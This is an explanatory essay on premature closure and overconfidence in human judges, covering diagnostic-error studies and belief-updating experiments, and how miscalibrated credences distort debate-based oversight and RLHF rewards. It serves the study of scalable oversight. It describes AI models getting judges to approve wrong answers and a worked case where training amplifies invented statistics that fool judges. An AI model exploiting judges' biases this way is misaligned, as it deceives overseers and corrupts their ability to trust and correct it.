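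For example, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in his upper abdomen. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, so a doctor might first suspect that the cancer has returned. But he has also drunk heavily, has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, and has a liver with an irregular surface. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis. A doctor who settled on cancer after hearing the history might never examine the liver, which would be premature closure. Another doctor might feel the irregular surface and think the cancer had spread, which is closer to how the mock jurors misread new evidence.

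In principle, a doctor could update the odds of each diagnosis by multiplying them by a number that measures how strongly each new finding supports it. But according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, these numbers are largely unavailable for findings from the patient's history and physical examination. An analyst therefore usually can't calculate how confident the doctor should have been when they decided to stop investigating.

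### Timing how carefully students read

The lawyer's case comes from an experiment in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, by Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026). They asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases. Each case could include a salient distracting detail that strongly suggested a wrong diagnosis, such as the lawyer's earlier cancer. Each student read four cases with this detail at the beginning, four with it at the end and four without it. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the researchers recorded how long students spent on each.

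| Position of the distracting detail | Average accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that matched the detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting detail | 27% | 13% | 0.490 seconds |
| Beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.436 seconds |
| End | 17% | 30% | 0.463 seconds |

Researchers had usually inferred premature closure from indirect signs, such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems. Al Essa and colleagues tried to measure it directly, through reading time. Students should read faster if the distracting detail made them settle on an answer, and more slowly if it left them torn between two.

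Students read 11% faster when the misleading detail came first, which would save about eight seconds on a 150-word case. They read the examination screen, which came after the detail, 16% faster. This is good evidence that an early misleading detail makes people spend less time on what follows.

The study is weaker evidence that faster reading caused the mistakes. When the detail came at the end, it misled almost as many students, although they had already read most of the case. Neither accuracy nor the number of matching mistakes differed significantly between the early and late versions, so most of the harm seems to have come from the detail itself. The average reading time for the late version was exactly halfway between those for the other two versions, so it isn't clear that only early details make people read faster.

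Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students might have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea. The researchers may also have encouraged haste by telling students to imagine a busy emergency room, work quickly and remember that first impressions are often correct. Because students couldn't order tests or skip a screen, the experiment measured how long they spent on the evidence rather than whether they stopped looking for it. The researchers didn't ask students how confident they were, so nobody knows whether the faster readers were also more certain.

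The experiment also can't show how often premature closure happens in hospitals, because the researchers chose cases that had misled people in earlier experiments and decided how many of those cases would contain the distracting detail.

### Why known errors can't give the overall rate

The best-known figures on premature closure come from reviews of diagnostic errors. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber and colleagues examined 100 errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured patients, 33 of them fatally. The researchers identified an average of almost six contributing factors per case in the 93 cases with a preventable cause, and premature closure was the most common factor.

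As with the mistaken New York debates, this doesn't show how common premature closure is overall, because the researchers didn't review the correct diagnoses. In a Swiss study of hospital patients, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 (15%) had at least one diagnostic error. If premature closure had occurred in three-quarters of those 52 cases, its overall rate could be anywhere from 11% to 96%, depending on how often doctors stopped too early but still made the correct diagnosis.

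The Swiss reviewers found that doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis in 40 of the 52 patients. This is an important failure, but it may not be premature closure, because some of those doctors may have considered every disease they could think of.

Later reviews can make bias counts from known errors look more general than they are. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, report that premature closure was the most prominent bias in one registry study. But that study covered patients who needed transfer to intensive care within 48 hours of admission, and it counted biases among those whose diagnoses did not match.

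A Dutch study avoided this problem by including patients whether or not anything had gone wrong. In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (2012), Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues had four experienced internists review the records of 247 patients with shortness of breath. The internists compared each record with a list of steps that experts had agreed should be part of a good diagnosis.

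| | Reviewers found a fault in the reasoning | Reviewers found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error | 28 patients | 6 patients |
| No diagnostic error | 135 patients | 78 patients |

The reviewers found faulty reasoning in 82% of the cases with errors and 63% of the cases without them, so someone who saw only the errors could overestimate how many of them it explained. Errors occurred in 17% of cases with faulty reasoning and 7% of cases without it, so faulty reasoning was associated with a higher risk but usually didn't lead to an error. The faults included forgotten questions and misread results as well as premature closure, so this study doesn't give a rate for premature closure either.

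### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Knowing that a diagnosis was wrong makes the reasoning behind it look worse. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and identify the cognitive biases in them from a list. The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was correct.

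They also disagreed about which biases were present. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement never exceeded 0.044. These doctors had an interest in the subject, since Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. A review that names premature closure as the leading cause of error may therefore partly reflect which labels the reviewers prefer.

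Hindsight could also explain some of the difference in the Dutch study, where records with a diagnostic error contained an average of 4.7 faults and the others 1.9. If knowing the outcome doubled the number of faults reviewers found, as it did with biases in the experiment, hindsight would account for most of the gap. The effect was probably smaller, because the Dutch reviewers worked from a fixed list of steps, and 98% of the faults they found were upheld after the researchers discussed them with the doctors involved. But when two reviewers read the same record, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it contained any fault.

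Researchers could reduce this problem by hiding the outcome from reviewers. The same would work for AI debates if the people labelling the transcripts didn't know which answer was correct.

### A bias or a lack of knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what causes premature closure. Croskerry and colleagues blame most cognitive errors in diagnosis on poor judgment and reasoning. They cite several studies, including the review of 100 errors, which found that lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. On this view, a doctor may know everything needed for the diagnosis but stop before using it.

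Al Essa and colleagues think premature closure results from confidence in a wrong early hypothesis. They blame misleading information, and suggest that people are vulnerable to it when they lack knowledge. In their group's earlier experiments, such information had no effect on doctors who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. The students in their study may well have lacked that knowledge, since their average accuracy was only 27% even without a distracting detail.

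Medical records alone can't settle this disagreement, because a doctor who doesn't know that a test is important leaves the same gap in the record as one who has stopped looking. The Dutch researchers therefore interviewed the doctors. One had skipped a blood test that can help rule out a clot in the lungs, explaining, "I already had a diagnosis for the patient." Another had not checked whether blood pressure dropped when the patient breathed in, because "to me, it is never an important factor". The first explanation sounds like premature closure and the second like a lack of knowledge. The researchers classified both as "mistakes", a category that included 58% of all the faults whose causes they classified, so even their interviews don't show which explanation is more common.

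In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the student experiment, Norman (2026) agrees that premature closure is a label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis rather than a cause of it. He also doubts that the students' mistakes showed bias. To a student, the distracting detail is one more fact about the patient. A patient who has had prostate cancer is more likely to have it again, so a computer applying Bayes' rule would also give more weight to that diagnosis. Norman reports that an AI simulation of such a computer confirmed this for the cirrhosis case.

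Norman's argument about the effect of including the detail is convincing. But as he acknowledges, it can't explain an effect of the detail's position, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the facts come in. Accuracy was six percentage points lower when the detail came first, but this difference could be due to chance, and a larger experiment could show whether it is real. If it is, students must be doing something other than weighing the facts by Bayes' rule.

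Even if the order makes no difference, students might still give the detail too much weight. All 12 details pointed to the wrong diagnosis, but among real patients a detail such as an earlier cancer sometimes points to the correct one. An experimenter could include cases where the detail is helpful, in the same proportion as among real patients. If students were still less accurate with the details than without them, they would be giving the details too much weight.

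The cause of premature closure matters for AI oversight because many overseers know less about a subject than the system they are judging. If the main cause is a lack of knowledge, telling overseers to keep an open mind may do little good, since they won't know which findings should change their minds. Norman says there is little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise biases reduces their errors.

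### Confidence that hardly changes

Doctors' confidence often falls only slightly when cases become much harder. In an online experiment published in 2013, 118 US internists diagnosed two easier cases and two harder ones. They received the evidence in four stages and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each stage. They were right 55.3% of the time on the easier cases and 5.8% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 7.2 means 72% confidence, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

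More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, as one would expect if confidence leads people to stop looking, but this was only a correlation. An average confidence rating of 6.4 is also far from certainty, and the averages don't show how many doctors reached an extreme credence. The result depends heavily on the two harder cases, which may have been unusually misleading.

A more recent study, *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, had a similar result. Between the easiest and hardest of its seven cases, participants' accuracy fell from 70% to 35%, and their average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

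Confidence is also a poor guide to which doctors are most accurate. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with doctors training in internal medicine, differences in average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. But the doctors had some sense of when they were struggling. They rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and reported putting more effort into them. Even so, they wanted to consult other resources only slightly more often when they were wrong (68% of cases) than when they were right (59%), and that difference could be due to chance.

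Researchers selected the cases in all these studies. Like other hard sets of questions, these cases might make doctors who mostly see easy ones look worse calibrated than they are at work.

### Fewer mistakes but more confident ones

AI advice can make doctors more accurate but also more confident in their remaining mistakes. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose five cases using either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, a language model for diagnosing rare diseases. The 76 who finished averaged 28% accuracy without the model and 49% with it. But they were highly confident in 27% of their wrong diagnoses without the model and 66% with it.

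Combining these figures gives the approximate result for every 100 diagnoses.

| Result per 100 diagnoses | Internet alone | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28 | 49 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 20 | 33 |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 52 | 17 |

The physicians with AI made fewer mistakes in total but more mistakes with high confidence. Suppose a hospital asked an expert to check every lower-confidence diagnosis, and the expert corrected all the mistakes among them. The physicians using RaDaR would then be left with 33 mistakes and the others with 20. An oversight system that sends only uncertain judgments for a second opinion could have the same problem.

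The trial was small, and its confidence analysis was exploratory. There is also no sign that the physicians with AI cut their work short, since both groups spent just under four minutes per case. They may have become more confident because the model's answer looked persuasive, as happened to the people who researched GPT-4's answers.

People's average confidence can look reasonable even when their confidence in each answer no longer helps to identify mistakes. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three cases and let half of them use ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. The students with the model were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The average confidence of those with the model was 7.0 out of 10, so they were slightly underconfident overall. But their confidence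 was almost unrelated to their accuracy, whereas higher confidence did predict a correct diagnosis among students without the model.

In one case, ChatGPT misled students about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before using the model, 25 of the 34 students in the AI group diagnosed her correctly. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Afterwards, only 18 students had the right diagnosis, and the number choosing the juvenile disease had risen from one to 13. Two students who had been right asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their original answer. They knew enough to find the mistake by asking about age, which fits Al Essa and colleagues' emphasis on knowledge.

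AI support doesn't always make doctors' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists and an AI model assessed brain tumours with and without each other's support. The radiologists' high-confidence judgments were on average 16 percentage points more accurate than their low-confidence ones without support, and 33 points more accurate with it. One possible reason is that radiologists can check a suggestion against the scan, whereas a doctor who has never seen a rare disease may have no good way to check the model's diagnosis.

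Well-calibrated people may also use AI advice better. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the judgments of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more.

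This is modest evidence that calibration helps. Martin measured calibration as the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy, so someone who was overconfident about some findings and underconfident about others could still score well. When he used expected calibration error, which would detect that pattern, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

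## Why do people settle early, and when is it reasonable?

People settle early because they overrate weak evidence, count the same evidence more than once, or discount objections once they feel sure. Some also dislike not having an answer. But a judge may stop because another round would take more time and effort than it is worth, which can be reasonable if the judge's confidence is accurate.

### Overrating weak evidence

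Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was to have come from each. One deck held more diamonds and the other more spades, and the size of the difference varied between questions. If diamonds make up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, seeing a diamond should raise a person's confidence that the card came from the first deck from 50% to 55%.

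People overreacted to cards that warranted less than about 64% confidence and underreacted to cards that warranted more. Measured in log-odds, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. In a follow-up with another 500 people, the crossover was at 68%. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but those that showed people a single piece of evidence had never used evidence that warranted less than 60% confidence.

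The researchers' explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but can only roughly estimate how strong it is. It makes sense to adjust a rough estimate towards the strength that evidence usually has, but doing so makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence weaker. In the first experiment, people acted on average as if evidence of true strength S had strength 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. As the explanation predicts, the pattern was stronger among people whose answers were more erratic.

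The pattern also appeared outside card problems. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each of several made or missed shots. A basket early in a game is weak evidence of who will win, but fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. Prices in sports betting markets likewise moved too much early in games and too little near the end.

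Overreacting to one weak clue does little harm, but the effect can build up. Suppose a judge hears 20 independent clues, each favouring the same answer by 1.1 to 1. Together they warrant 87% confidence. If the judge weighs them one at a time and overreacts to each as the formula above predicts, their confidence will reach 95%.

This may not happen if the clues arrive together, because people in the card experiment reacted less to three cards than to one card of the same total strength. The basketball fans received their evidence one play at a time and still overreacted in the early quarters.

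However, the formula can't explain a sudden leap to certainty. The judge in the Venus debate reported 99% confidence. If the quotation favoured the judge's answer by 4 to 1, it warranted 80%, and the formula predicts that a typical person would report 76%.

How people react to new information also depends on the task. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred what had produced it and overreacted when they revised a forecast. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict more overreaction when a problem is complex. A debate between two answers is fairly simple in this respect, so an overseer may be more likely to overreact when checking a long report for any kind of error.

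### Counting one fact three times

People can also overrate evidence by failing to notice that several pieces of it share a source. In an experiment from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), students estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers gave independent estimates, which in one problem were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best guess was their average, 7.75.

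One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants in this group knew how the computers had produced the numbers, so they could work backwards to the original estimates. Someone who averaged the four numbers shown to this group would answer 9.88, which gives too much weight to the 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

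Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale from 0, for allowing fully for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score in the basic version was 0.68, though most people were near one end or the other. Tripling the stakes made participants spend longer on the problems but didn't make their answers more accurate. They could do the arithmetic, but many of them hadn't noticed that they needed to. The median score fell to zero when there were only two computers, and most people also answered correctly when they worked on both versions of the problem, which drew their attention to the difference.

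Suppose an AI debater quotes a passage that favours its answer by 4 to 1, paraphrases the passage in the second round, and mentions it again in the third. The judge has still seen only one piece of evidence and should be at 80%. A judge who counts it as three independent pieces will multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get 64 to 1, and reach 98.5%. Even a judge who gives each repeat half weight in log-odds will reach 94%.

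Repeating a quotation can give the judge a little new information. If the opponent has had two chances to answer it and hasn't, that suggests there is no good answer. But this evidence comes from the opponent's silence, and the judge should weigh it separately from the quoted passage.

Enke and Zimmermann measured participants' estimates of a quantity, not their confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often this mistake leaves people nearly certain. The errors also had no overall direction, because the number participants overweighted was as likely to be too high as too low. In a debate, however, debaters can choose what to repeat, so a judge who makes this mistake will tend to favour the side that repeats itself more.

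### Discounting objections

High confidence can itself make people less responsive to later evidence. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) tested this with clouds of moving dots. Participants watched a cloud for about a third of a second, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second cloud and judged again. The second cloud always drifted in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had been wrong had a reason to switch.

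Confident people are usually right more often, which by itself would make them change their minds less. The researchers therefore needed to raise confidence without raising accuracy. They made more dots move in the wrong direction and added enough in the right direction to keep the task equally hard. Among 28 participants, this raised average confidence by only about two percentage points, and accuracy stayed the same. People whose confidence rose more tended to have a larger drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69. The same relationship appeared in two further groups, though all three groups were small.

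People can reasonably change their minds less often as deliberation goes on. If a judge is 90% confident and then hears evidence that favours the other side by 9 to 1, their confidence should drop to 50%. A judge who started at 60% should drop to about 14%. The first judge's higher confidence is reasonable if the earlier evidence justified it. But the judge would be biased if they gave the new evidence less weight because it was unwelcome, for example by treating it as only 3 to 1 and dropping only to 75%.

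Rollwage and colleagues used response times from 23 people to separate two effects of confidence and found both. Confident people started closer to their original answer and took in evidence against it more slowly. In brain recordings from another 25 people, the response to contrary evidence nearly disappeared after confident decisions.

A later brain-recording experiment suggests that people may register contrary evidence without using it. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025), participants chose between two possible sources halfway through a series of visual clues. Their brains precisely encoded later clues that contradicted this choice, but those clues had little effect on the final answer. If this also happens in debates, a judge who has discounted an objection might still be able to reconsider it, because the judge took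 it in.

Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, found a similar effect with more deliberate judgments. They showed people a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, then picked a square at random. Participants estimated the chance that it was white, saw the result of an imperfect test of its colour, and estimated again. Someone who knows that 70% of the squares are white should react to the test as much as someone who thinks the share is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, since both start with a 70% chance. But after the longer look, participants were more confident in their starting estimate and gave the test result less weight. They all did the quick version first, so practice or boredom might explain part of the difference.

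The results with moving dots and coloured squares fit the finding that mock jurors distorted new testimony more when they were surer of the side they favoured, though neither task is much like a debate. Rollwage and colleagues point out that discounting contrary evidence might help when that evidence is often misleading. In a debate, one side is defending a false answer, but a judge who discounts whichever side they already disbelieve will have trouble discovering that they picked the wrong side.

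### Wanting an answer

In *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster argue that people sometimes settle early because they want a definite answer more than any particular one. They call this desire the need for closure. It makes people "seize" on early information that offers an answer, then "freeze" on that answer and resist changing it.

In an experiment that Kruglanski and Webster published with Adena Klem in 1993, people discussed a legal case with a partner, some of them while a noisy printer ran. The researchers expected the noise to make people more eager to finish. It made participants harder to persuade if they already had enough information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they didn't. The same pressure to finish could make a debate judge easy to persuade with an opening statement and hard to persuade afterwards.

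Webster and Kruglanski also wrote a 42-item questionnaire to measure how strong this need is in different people. It covers preferences for order and predictability, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. Steven Neuberg, Nicole Judice and Stephen West objected in 1997 that the decisiveness items measure something separate, so two people with the same total could be quite different. They also argued that much of the rest overlaps with an older measure of liking for structure. Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel later argued that the decisiveness items measured the ability to decide quickly rather than the wish to do so, and wrote replacements. A judge's total score is therefore a doubtful predictor of whether they will settle too early.

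The printer experiment also has a rival explanation that is less favorable to the theory. Noise makes thinking harder, which gives people a good reason to do less of it, even if they have no special desire for an answer.

### When another round is not worth its cost

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to decide when to stop collecting evidence. In his sequential probability ratio test, the investigator examines one item at a time and stops as soon as the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough.

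Suppose a person is drawing chips from one of the two bags described earlier, in which 75% and 25% of the chips are red, and wants to be at least 95% sure which bag it is. They should stop when one colour leads by three chips, because the evidence then favours one bag by 27 to 1. A little under half the time, the first three chips will match and the person will stop there. They will draw 5.6 chips on average, while someone who fixed the number in advance would need 11 to be as accurate. Stopping after three matching chips is no more hasty than stopping after nine chips with six of one colour and three of the other, because the evidence is equally strong.

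*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treats the general case, in which mistakes cause losses and gathering more evidence uses resources. A person should continue as long as the expected gain from more evidence outweighs the resources it takes, and should otherwise act on what they know. *How to sample and when to stop sampling* (Adusumilli) applies the same reasoning to experiments that compare two treatments.

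In the New York debates, each extra round lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points on a logarithmic scale. The most a judge can expect to gain from further evidence is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. For a credence of p, this is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). At 97%, it is 0.19 bits. Above about 99.4%, it is less than 0.05 bits, so a judge would expect to lose points by asking for another round, even one that revealed the answer for certain.

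Real rounds seldom reveal the answer for certain. The last column below shows how likely the next round must be to expose a wrong answer for that round to be worth 0.05, assuming it never casts doubt on a right answer.

| Credence | Uncertainty left (bits) | Most extra rounds that could pay | Chance of exposing a wrong answer needed to justify one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 9 | 15% |
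| 95% | 0.29 | 5 | 22% |
| 97% | 0.19 | 3 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1 | 68% |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | 0 | None is enough |

The last column is calculated for one round at a time. If one side needs a round to raise an objection and the other needs a round to answer it, the two rounds together may be worth 0.10 even though the first alone isn't worth 0.05. To follow the rule exactly, a judge would have to work backwards from the last possible round.

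The burden of continuing a debate can justify ending it, but not becoming more confident in the answer. The New York judge who was tired of the debate and the emojis might reasonably have stopped at 75% confidence.

People are not very good at judging what more evidence is worth. In another part of the card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy one card for $0.50, two for $1.50 or three for $3. When a card would justify only 55% confidence, it was not worth the price, but most participants bought at least one. When a card would justify 73% confidence, the best choice was to buy all three, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, and some participants may have avoided the highest and lowest options. But the pattern is consistent with people overestimating weak evidence and underestimating strong evidence. A judge with the same tendency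 might hear several rounds of minor points and then decline the round that would settle the matter.

### The right rule with the wrong number

The stopping rule works only if the judge's credence is accurate. Suppose judgments reported at 97% are right only 88% of the time, the accuracy of the most confident judgments in New York's debates between people. The true uncertainty is 0.53 bits rather than 0.19, so a judge who follows the rule correctly will still stop too soon.

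For example, suppose the next round has a 20% chance of exposing a wrong answer, and a judge needs to expect a gain of at least 0.05 bits to justify continuing. A judge who is 97% confident in their answer will value the round at 0.03 bits and stop. If the judge's real chance of being right is 88%, the round is worth about 0.08 bits to someone who knows this, and the judge should have continued.

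The judge who stops at 97% expects an average score of −0.19 but will get −0.65. Reporting 88% instead would raise the average by 0.12, to −0.53, without any more debate. The remaining loss can shrink only if the judge learns more about the answer.

Some questions in the New York debates had a faulty answer key, so further rounds could not have removed all of that uncertainty. Listening longer could therefore have gained at most 0.53 bits, and probably less.

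A judge who follows the rule may also stop too early for the project, because they consider only their own gains and losses. They lose 0.05 points, or a few minutes' pay, for another round and weigh this against their own score. The people who train an AI system on the verdict may lose much more from a mistake than the judge does. Raising the reward for accuracy or lowering the penalty for extra rounds would bring the judge's interests closer to the project's, but it wouldn't help a judge who already sees nothing left to learn.

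### Too little movement on strong evidence

Some judges need to change their confidence more than they do. If a debater produces a passage that favours its answer by 19 to 1, a judge who began 50% confident in that answer should become 95% confident. The formula from the card experiment predicts that a typical person will stop at 88%, and telling that person to stay uncertain would make the error worse.

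Suppose a judge responds to such advice by halving every log-odds they would otherwise have reported.

| Evidence | Warranted credence | Typical credence by the formula | Typical credence after halving the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty clues of 1.1 to 1, weighed one at a time | 87% | 95% | 81% |
| One passage of 19 to 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% |

The advice improves the judge's expected logarithmic score by about 0.05 when the evidence is a series of weak clues, but lowers it by about 0.20 when the evidence is one strong passage. It would do more good than harm only if the first kind of case were more than about four times as common as the second. It would also prolong debates that should end, because a judge who is 73% confident when 95% is warranted has 0.84 bits of apparent uncertainty left, rather than 0.29, and will keep asking for more rounds.

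Erring towards caution may still be safer. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer proved that an adversary can exploit people who overreact to evidence but not people who underreact, and they suggest that this may be why underreaction is so common. An AI debater that knows how its judge responds to arguments could be such an adversary. But the two researchers assume that a person can always refuse a bet. An overseer usually has to give a verdict, and one who underreacts to strong evidence may approve an answer that the evidence has already refuted.

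If people misjudge both kinds of evidence because they can't tell how strong it is, judges need help estimating its strength, which a general instruction to be less certain doesn't provide.

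## How do premature 0s and 1s distort the signal used to train and assess AI?

Premature 0s and 1s can make a model learn far too much from weak evidence, and they can hide faults that a second look would have revealed. The damage in training depends on how the developer records a judgment and converts it into a reward. Models have learned to get both people and AI judges to approve wrong answers. But nobody seems to have trained a model on human credences that change over a debate, so how a judge's early certainty affects a model's behaviour is still partly theoretical.

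### From credence to reward

RLHF usually turns people's comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the gap between two outputs' rewards is the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first output to the second. A preference of 50% gives a gap of 0, 75% gives 1.1 and 99% gives 4.6. A judge who reports 99% when the evidence supports 75% therefore makes the gap about four times too large.

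To limit how far training changes the model, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, called the KL penalty, that grows as the model moves away from its original version. A constant, τ, sets the strength of the penalty. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, training multiplies the odds of the preferred output over the other by (p/(1−p))^(1/τ), where p is the probability given to that preference. If τ is 1, a preference of 75% triples those odds and a preference of 99% multiplies them by 99. If τ is 0.5, the multipliers are 9 and 9,801.

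*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty stops working when the recorded preference for an output is 100%. The reward gap becomes infinite, so the best policy never produces the rejected output, whatever τ is. A small sample can produce a recorded preference of 100% even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer an output, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

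In practice, developers constrain the reward model, so it never learns an infinite gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, lacks that protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore proposed IPO, which rewards the probability instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty stays effective. They tested IPO on simple artificial problems rather than on a language model.

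The table compares the two kinds of reward for a model choosing between two outputs that are equally common in the data. The penalty in each case is chosen so that a 75% preference triples the odds.

| Recorded preference | Bradley-Terry reward gap | Odds multiplied by, with log-odds | Odds multiplied by, with IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 19 | 7.2 |
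| 99% | 4.6 | 99 | 8.6 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 9 |

Recording 75% as 99% makes the multiplier 33 times too large with log-odds, but only about three times too large with IPO. But IPO treats a premature 99% the same as a justified one, so it limits the multiplier for both. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) instead changes the penalty, using chi-squared divergence, which rises faster than the KL penalty when a model makes an output much more likely than it used to be.

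### What a binary label leaves out

Many preference datasets keep only the judge's choice, so a judge who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure leave the same record. One advantage is that an exaggerated 99% carries no extra weight. But binary labels can make the data look more certain than any judge was. If ten judges are each 55% sure that output A is better, all ten will choose A, and 100% of the labels will favor A.

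Binary labels also throw away useful information. Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 55% sure in half of all comparisons and 99% sure in the other half. The judge's credences leave an average of 0.54 bits of uncertainty about which output is better, while the choices alone, which are right 77% of the time, leave 0.78 bits.

The gap a reward model learns from the 55% comparisons depends on how consistently the judge picks one kind of output. If the judge picks each kind about equally often, the reward model will correctly learn a small gap. But if a slight preference for long answers decides every close comparison, every label will favour the longer answer, and the reward model will learn a large gap in favour of length even though the judge was never more than 55% sure.

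### Errors that averaging can't remove

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that random errors should average out over training, so only systematic errors are worrying. Suppose each judge is wrong on 30% of 1,000 comparisons. If their errors are independent, a majority of 25 judges will be wrong on only about 17 comparisons. If the same 300 comparisons mislead every judge, the majority will be wrong on all 300, however many judges vote.

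Even random errors can bias the signal towards certainty if the developer converts credences to log-odds before averaging them. Suppose the evidence warrants 75%, and a careless judge reports 99% half the time and 51% the other half. The average credence is still 75%. But the reward gaps, which are the log-odds, are 4.60 and 0.04, and their average of 2.3 corresponds to a credence of 91%. Averaging the credences first would avoid this bias.

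Adding judges helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors within juries made up of copies of one AI model, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one test, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. By the standard formula for correlated samples, nine jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent. People probably differ more than copies of a model do, but the same misleading passage can still fool most of them.

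Training can also make a rare systematic error common. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain an invented statistic that makes judges 99% sure they are better than a standard answer. Judges correctly give the other outputs a 75% preference over that answer. The outputs with invented statistics then get a reward 3.5 higher than the others, so if τ is 1, training raises their share from 1% to 25%. If τ is 0.5, their share rises to 92%. A developer who had tested the judges only on the original model's outputs would have seen this error in 1% of cases.

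A low average error rate is not very reassuring if the model can learn where the errors are. Buhl and colleagues don't know how much systematic error would be safe. Because they can't tell where the training signal fails, they assume every remaining error leads to the worst possible outcome.

### Weighting judgments by confidence

Counting all judgments equally seems wasteful if some are better than others. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists whether confidence weighting could improve alignment as an open question. A developer could give less weight to choices a rater is unsure about, or to raters who are poorly calibrated.

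Suppose two judges are each 60% sure of the right answer and a third is 99% sure of the wrong one. The result depends on how the developer combines their judgments.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One vote each | The right answer wins by 2 to 1 |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | The right answer wins by 1.20 to 0.99 |
| Average credence | 40% for the right answer |
| Added log-odds | 2% for the right answer |
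| Added log-odds, with the 99% corrected to 88% | 23% for the right answer |

Adding judges' log-odds is the correct way to combine their judgments if they have independent evidence and their confidence is justified. It also gives the most weight to the most extreme credences. It takes twelve judges at 60% to outweigh one who is 99% sure of the opposite answer. If that judge's 99% judgments are right only 88% of the time, like the most confident judgments in New York's debates between people, five judges at 60% should be enough.

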